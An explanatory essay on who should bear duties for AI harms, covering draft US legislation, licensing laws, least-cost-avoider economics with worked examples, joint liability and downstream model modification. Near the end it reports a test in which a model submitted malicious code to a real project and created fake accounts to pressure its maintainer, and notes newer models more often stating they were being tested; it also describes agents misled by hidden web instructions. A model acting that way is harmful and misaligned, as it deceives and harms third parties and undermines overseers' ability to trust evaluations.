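*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft Senate bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September.

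Under a licence, a company has to wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a model. If the government instead has the power to block a release, an understaffed regulator may let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. That risk would depend largely on whether the final bill made developers submit models for testing and wait for the result. The duty of care would matter in either case, because a developer could be at fault even if the government had not objected.

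If Congress worded it broadly enough, a federal law limited to catastrophic dangers could cancel Colorado's protections for people refused a job or a loan without replacing them.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on September 24. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reported. A single year-long violation could bring fines of about $91 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

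Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued that month for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to Soares. The proposal puts no legal duty on any of them unless a government adopts it. The Commission replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

### Does any law license deployers?

| Law or proposal | Duties of developers and product makers | Duties of a business that uses the AI | Permission needed first? |
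|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess high-risk systems before sale; document general-purpose models and reduce serious risks from the most powerful | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report dangers | Not to use AI; some products need an outside assessor before sale |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents; annual audits in Illinois | None | No |
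| Colorado, from 2027 | Give documentation to deployers | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | No |
| South Korea | Manage risks of high-impact AI and of very large models | Similar duties if it offers a high-impact service to others | No |
| China's filing rules | Test and file public services that could influence opinion | None for purely internal use | In practice yes, for the service |
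| Senate draft | Take care to prevent catastrophic risks | None reported | The government could block a release |

None of these laws requires a deployer to show that its staff and procedures are good enough before it uses AI. China comes closest, but its regulator mainly judges the content a service produces. California's register of AI auditors does not cover deployers, and Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill.

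When a deployer needs a licence, the requirement usually comes from the law governing its trade, as with remote triage in England. The EU, the American states and South Korea have so far written general duties into their AI laws and left the licensing of clinics, banks and taxi firms to other regulators.

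## Which party can prevent which harm most cheaply?

AI laws divide duties mainly by role, such as provider or deployer. Economists who study accidents start instead with who can prevent a harm and at what cost. Their theory is mostly about liability, but it also helps in deciding who should need a licence or a certificate, because a duty achieves little if its holder can't prevent the harm.

### The least-cost avoider

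The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued around 1970 that the law should generally make that party pay for the harm. Judges do not need exact figures to apply this principle. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that judges decide which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on that comparison. The old rule that carriers paid for lost goods fits this test fairly well.

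Suppose 10,000 businesses deploy the same model, and a fault in it costs each of them $500 a year, or $5 million in total. The developer can remove the fault for $1 million. The deployers can instead catch the errors by checking the model's work, which costs $300 per business, or $3 million in total.

Now suppose the fault depends on how each business uses the model. The model might misread one clinic's abbreviations and another clinic's appointment codes. The developer would have to spend $10 million testing the model in all 10,000 settings to find every such fault. The deployers' checks would still cost $300 each, or $3 million in total.

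| Who acts | Cost if the fault is in the model itself | Cost if the fault depends on local use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million in harm | $5 million in harm |
| Every deployer | $3 million | $3 million |
| The developer | $1 million | $10 million |

If deployers bore the losses from the first fault, each would spend $300 to avoid losing $500, and together they would spend three times what the developer would need to fix it. If the developer had to pay for the second fault, it would pay $5 million in compensation rather than spend $10 million on tests. The deployers would expect compensation and have no reason to check, so the harm would continue even though $3 million of checks could prevent it.

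Which option is cheaper also depends on the number of deployers. The developer pays $1 million once for its fix, while each deployer pays $300 for its checks, so the fix is cheaper if the model has more than about 3,333 deployers. That makes the fix cheaper for a popular general-purpose model, which easily passes that number, but not for a specialised product with 200 customers.

### When both have to take care

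Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident alone. Often neither can. A developer might train its model to ask patients better questions, and a clinic might train its nurses to spot bad advice, but some errors would get past either precaution alone. In the next example, the developer's precaution costs $1.5 million, and the deployers' precaution costs the same in total, or $150 per deployer.

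| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Developer only | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Deployers only | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Both | $3 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

The best result is for both the developer and the deployers to take care, but neither would if each paid for half of the harm. If the deployers take care, the developer's precaution reduces the harm by another $2.5 million. The developer pays for only half of that harm, so it would have to spend $1.5 million to save itself $1.25 million. The deployers face the same choice, so they don't take care either.

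A negligence rule can solve this problem. In the version Shavell analyses, a party pays only if it was careless, and if it was the only careless one, it pays for all the harm. A developer that skipped its $1.5 million precaution while the deployers took theirs would owe $3 million, so it would rather take the precaution. The deployers have the same incentive.

The drawback of a negligence rule is that a court has to decide how much care was reasonable, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. Nobody has settled how thoroughly a developer should test a model or how closely a nurse should check its output. A licence or a certification standard could help by specifying some of the precautions in advance.

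The economic argument is also a reason not to exempt any party from responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a party with no exposure to losses will invest too little in preventing them. It gives the example of a human supervisor who is held responsible for approving an AI system's last step, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

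### Rules in advance or payment afterwards

Even when it's clear who should prevent a harm, the law can either impose rules beforehand or make that party pay afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four considerations:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the danger
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
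- whether anyone would be likely to sue
- how much each system costs to run.

In the first example, the developer has a reason to fix its model only if it expects to pay more than $1 million of the $5 million in losses. More than a fifth of the businesses would have to claim successfully, and few would go to court over $500. Judges could raise the damages to make up for the missing claims. If only one business in ten claimed, each award would have to be $5,000. But a judge would seldom know how many businesses had not claimed. A rule requiring developers to fix known faults would avoid this problem.

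Rules have drawbacks too. A regulator that knows less than the developer may require the wrong precautions. It must also inspect careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. Liability therefore suits a model that writes bad product descriptions, while advance rules are more useful where the harm could be enormous or hard to trace. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither is always better and that using both is generally best.

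### Contracts and hidden faults

In theory, companies could correct a badly placed duty by bargaining. If deployers had to bear the losses from the first fault, the developer could offer a corrected model for an extra $150. The fix would cost the developer $1 million and bring in $1.5 million, and each deployer would save half the cost of checking.

This works only if the deployers know about the fault and can tell that the new model is better. Shavell explains that when customers can't tell a careful company's product from a careless one's, a company can't charge more for being careful. It then has little reason to take care unless the law makes it pay for harm.

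Contracts can also move a duty to the wrong party. The developer's terms might include an indemnity clause, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's legal costs. If 10,000 clinics had to accept such a clause, the developer would lose its reason to spend $1 million on the fix, even though it was still legally responsible. The clinics would spend $3 million on checks instead. A large hospital group could refuse the clause or demand a discount, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

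It can also be hard to establish who caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. The injured person would struggle to prove each company's share. The paper suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste, under which, by the paper's account, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Shifting the burden of proof would help because the companies hold most of the evidence.

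Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest a practical way to trace a fault. If the developer keeps a copy of the original model, investigators can ask it the question that led to the mistake and see whether it makes the same one. If only the adapted version fails, the firm that adapted it is probably responsible. A single comparison would not be enough, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. The method may also be inconclusive when a harmless behavior in the original model becomes dangerous only when combined with the firm's instructions.

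### Deployers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a small firm has $200,000 in assets, and its chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of causing $5 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000, and a $50,000 precaution would prevent it. But the firm can't lose more than it owns:

10% × $200,000 = $20,000

The firm would have to spend $50,000 to save an expected $20,000, so the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough to make it act.

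Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, is a recent example of a company with serious claims against it and too little money to pay them. Several families sued over the deaths of teenagers who had used it. Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability.

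Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt and says the company blamed high development costs. In early December, Character.AI announced a bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. People with unpaid claims may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

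The threat of future damages is a much weaker deterrent to a company that is already running out of money. Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't prove that it neglected safety because it expected never to pay damages, and lawsuits were only one of its problems. The families who settled had also sued Google, a far richer company that had employed the founders before they started Character.AI and later rehired them. The settlement did not resolve whether Google was legally responsible.

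A licence could require deployers to carry insurance, since many small firms will not buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover pays to insure $90,000 of losses that they could never have paid themselves. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can see its customer's precautions and charge accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make the customer less careful. The regulator could instead refuse licences to firms with few assets, but that would also shut out some small firms whose services do more good than harm.

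### Joint liability

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes making developers and deployers jointly liable for some harms. It divides the cases by whether the developer keeps updating the system and whether someone has manipulated it.

| Source of the problem | System that rarely changes | System under continual update |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as new facts or laws | Developer | Developer |
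| People manipulating the system | Deployer | Both |

Their example of a system that rarely changes is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country introduces a new kind of plate, the developer should update the software. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park bears the loss. A chatbot changes much more often and may learn from what users type, so its developer and deployer would share responsibility for protecting it from manipulation.

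Kretschmer and colleagues would also require both companies to correct unlawful results quickly, and would not let the developer pass this duty to its customers by contract. That would suit the triage assistant, because the clinic sees the bad advice but only the developer can change the model, and the developer may not know that the advice was bad.

The scheme does not always pick the least-cost avoider, though. If the same fake plate fooled cameras at 10,000 car parks, the developer could probably fix the software for much less than the car parks would spend on guards.

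Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible but also hold its suppliers to account, according to how much each contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have prevented it. This more flexible approach is closer to the economic theory, but it would make it harder for a company to predict what it owed.

A stronger form, called joint and several liability, lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of the companies at fault. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns 70% of the blame to a bankrupt software firm and 30% to a hospital. If each owes only its own share, the patient gets only the hospital's $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays the full $1 million and can try to recover $700,000 from the software firm.

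*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study using mock jurors, recommends this rule for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. It found that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent clinic negligent just so that somebody can pay the victim, although mock jurors don't have to decide whether a real patient goes without compensation. The study also acknowledges that the rule could be expensive for small companies. If the rule also covered developers, they would have a reason to vet their customers and require them to carry insurance, but they might stop selling to small clinics.

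### Firms that modify a model

Downstream developers, such as the software firm that makes the triage assistant, can make a safe model dangerous. They can do this by accident, since even training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with the risk.

| Option | Main advantage | Main problem |
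|---|---|---|
| Regulate the firms that modify models | The regulator can stop a firm that makes a model more dangerous | There are thousands of them, many too small to assess the risks well |
| Make the original developer guard against risky changes | Far fewer companies to supervise | It has little control over open-weight models, and may ban useful changes to others |
| Use existing liability law and voluntary guidance | No new legislation | Victims may struggle to prove fault, and careless firms can ignore the guidance |

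The number of firms is a serious obstacle to licensing deployers. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of the year. But a model's original developer can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. Adapting a model typically costs less than 1% of what it cost to train, and can improve its performance on some tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training would.

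Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. They also say that governments regulating the original developers should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. If these measures didn't prevent enough harm, governments could regulate downstream developers directly. The rules would cover a firm only if it had modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly or had other reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show either that its changes were safe or that it had dealt with the danger.

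These rules probably wouldn't cover the triage firm unless it changed the safeguards or its training made the model much more capable in a high-risk field. That gap wouldn't matter much if medical device law already covered the assistant.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of harm from modified models, partly because the cause is hard to prove. Waiting for more evidence is therefore sensible for ordinary harms, but much less so when a modified model could help someone kill thousands of people.

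### Five harms compared

| Harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | What that party still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | The firm that sells the hiring software | Decide what each job requires |
| Wrong medical advice | The developer, software firm or clinic, depending on the fault | Fix the other parties' faults |
| An agent misled by a hostile web page | The developer and deployer together | Stop people from writing such pages |
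| Help with a biological weapon | The developer | Control copies of an open-weight model |
| A model acting harmfully before release | The developer, or whoever runs the test | Guarantee that it will report its own failures |

Biased hiring can be almost impossible for a single employer to detect. Suppose a program selects 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. An employer with 50 applicants of each sex would see it choose about 15 men and 12 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A vendor with 250,000 applicants of each sex would see it choose about 75,000 men and 60,000 women, and could hardly miss the difference. But the employer chooses the criteria. If it tells the program to reject anyone with a career gap, it may exclude many mothers for no good reason.

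American law may be moving towards holding both developers and deployers responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 ruling in *Mobley v Workday* that let a job applicant pursue a claim that a software vendor had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

With wrong medical advice, the answer depends on what went wrong. The developer can reduce invented facts for all its customers at once. The software firm is better placed to make sure the assistant asks about chest pain, and only the clinic can ensure that a nurse is free. The clinic should still be the patient's first point of contact, because the patient can't be expected to know which of the three failed.

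In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules quite cheaply. A clinic can't check a chatbot's medical advice as easily, which is a reason to let it recover money from its suppliers when they are at fault.

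The developer can train an AI agent's model to ignore hidden instructions on web pages, and the deployer can limit what the agent may do. If the model resists 99% of 10,000 attacks, 100 get past it. If a person must then approve every payment or data transfer and catches 90% of the bad ones, ten get through. Both precautions are worthwhile, as in the second worked example. The deployer's precaution can be very cheap, since an agent that only summarises news doesn't need to make payments.

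The case for advance rules is clearest when an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The attacker is unlikely to care about lawsuits, and the damage could exceed what any AI company could pay. A deployer such as a clinic cannot practically find out whether its model knows how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer can remove such material from the training data, test what the model knows and make it refuse suspicious requests, though none of these measures is fully reliable because current tests can prove little. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can also screen their customers, so the cheapest precaution may sometimes lie outside the AI industry.

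A model can also do harm before anyone has bought it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute said that no harm resulted. Anthropic had trained the model, while the institute had chosen the test conditions, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

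The institute could have prevented this attack most cheaply by cutting off internet access or limiting it to a few approved sites. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report published in October, found that the model attacked just as often in replays where it learned that its target was a real, unrelated person.

Only Anthropic could change the model's behaviour everywhere else. Its newer models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that better training can help. But their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain the improvement. Until developers can reliably train this behaviour out, whoever runs a dangerous test needs to contain it. A licence that covered only the developer's own premises would not have covered this test.

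Liability is a weak protection against such accidents, because outsiders may never learn that a model has harmed them. Governments can sue on the public's behalf. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case could help establish what care a developer owes people who have never used its products.
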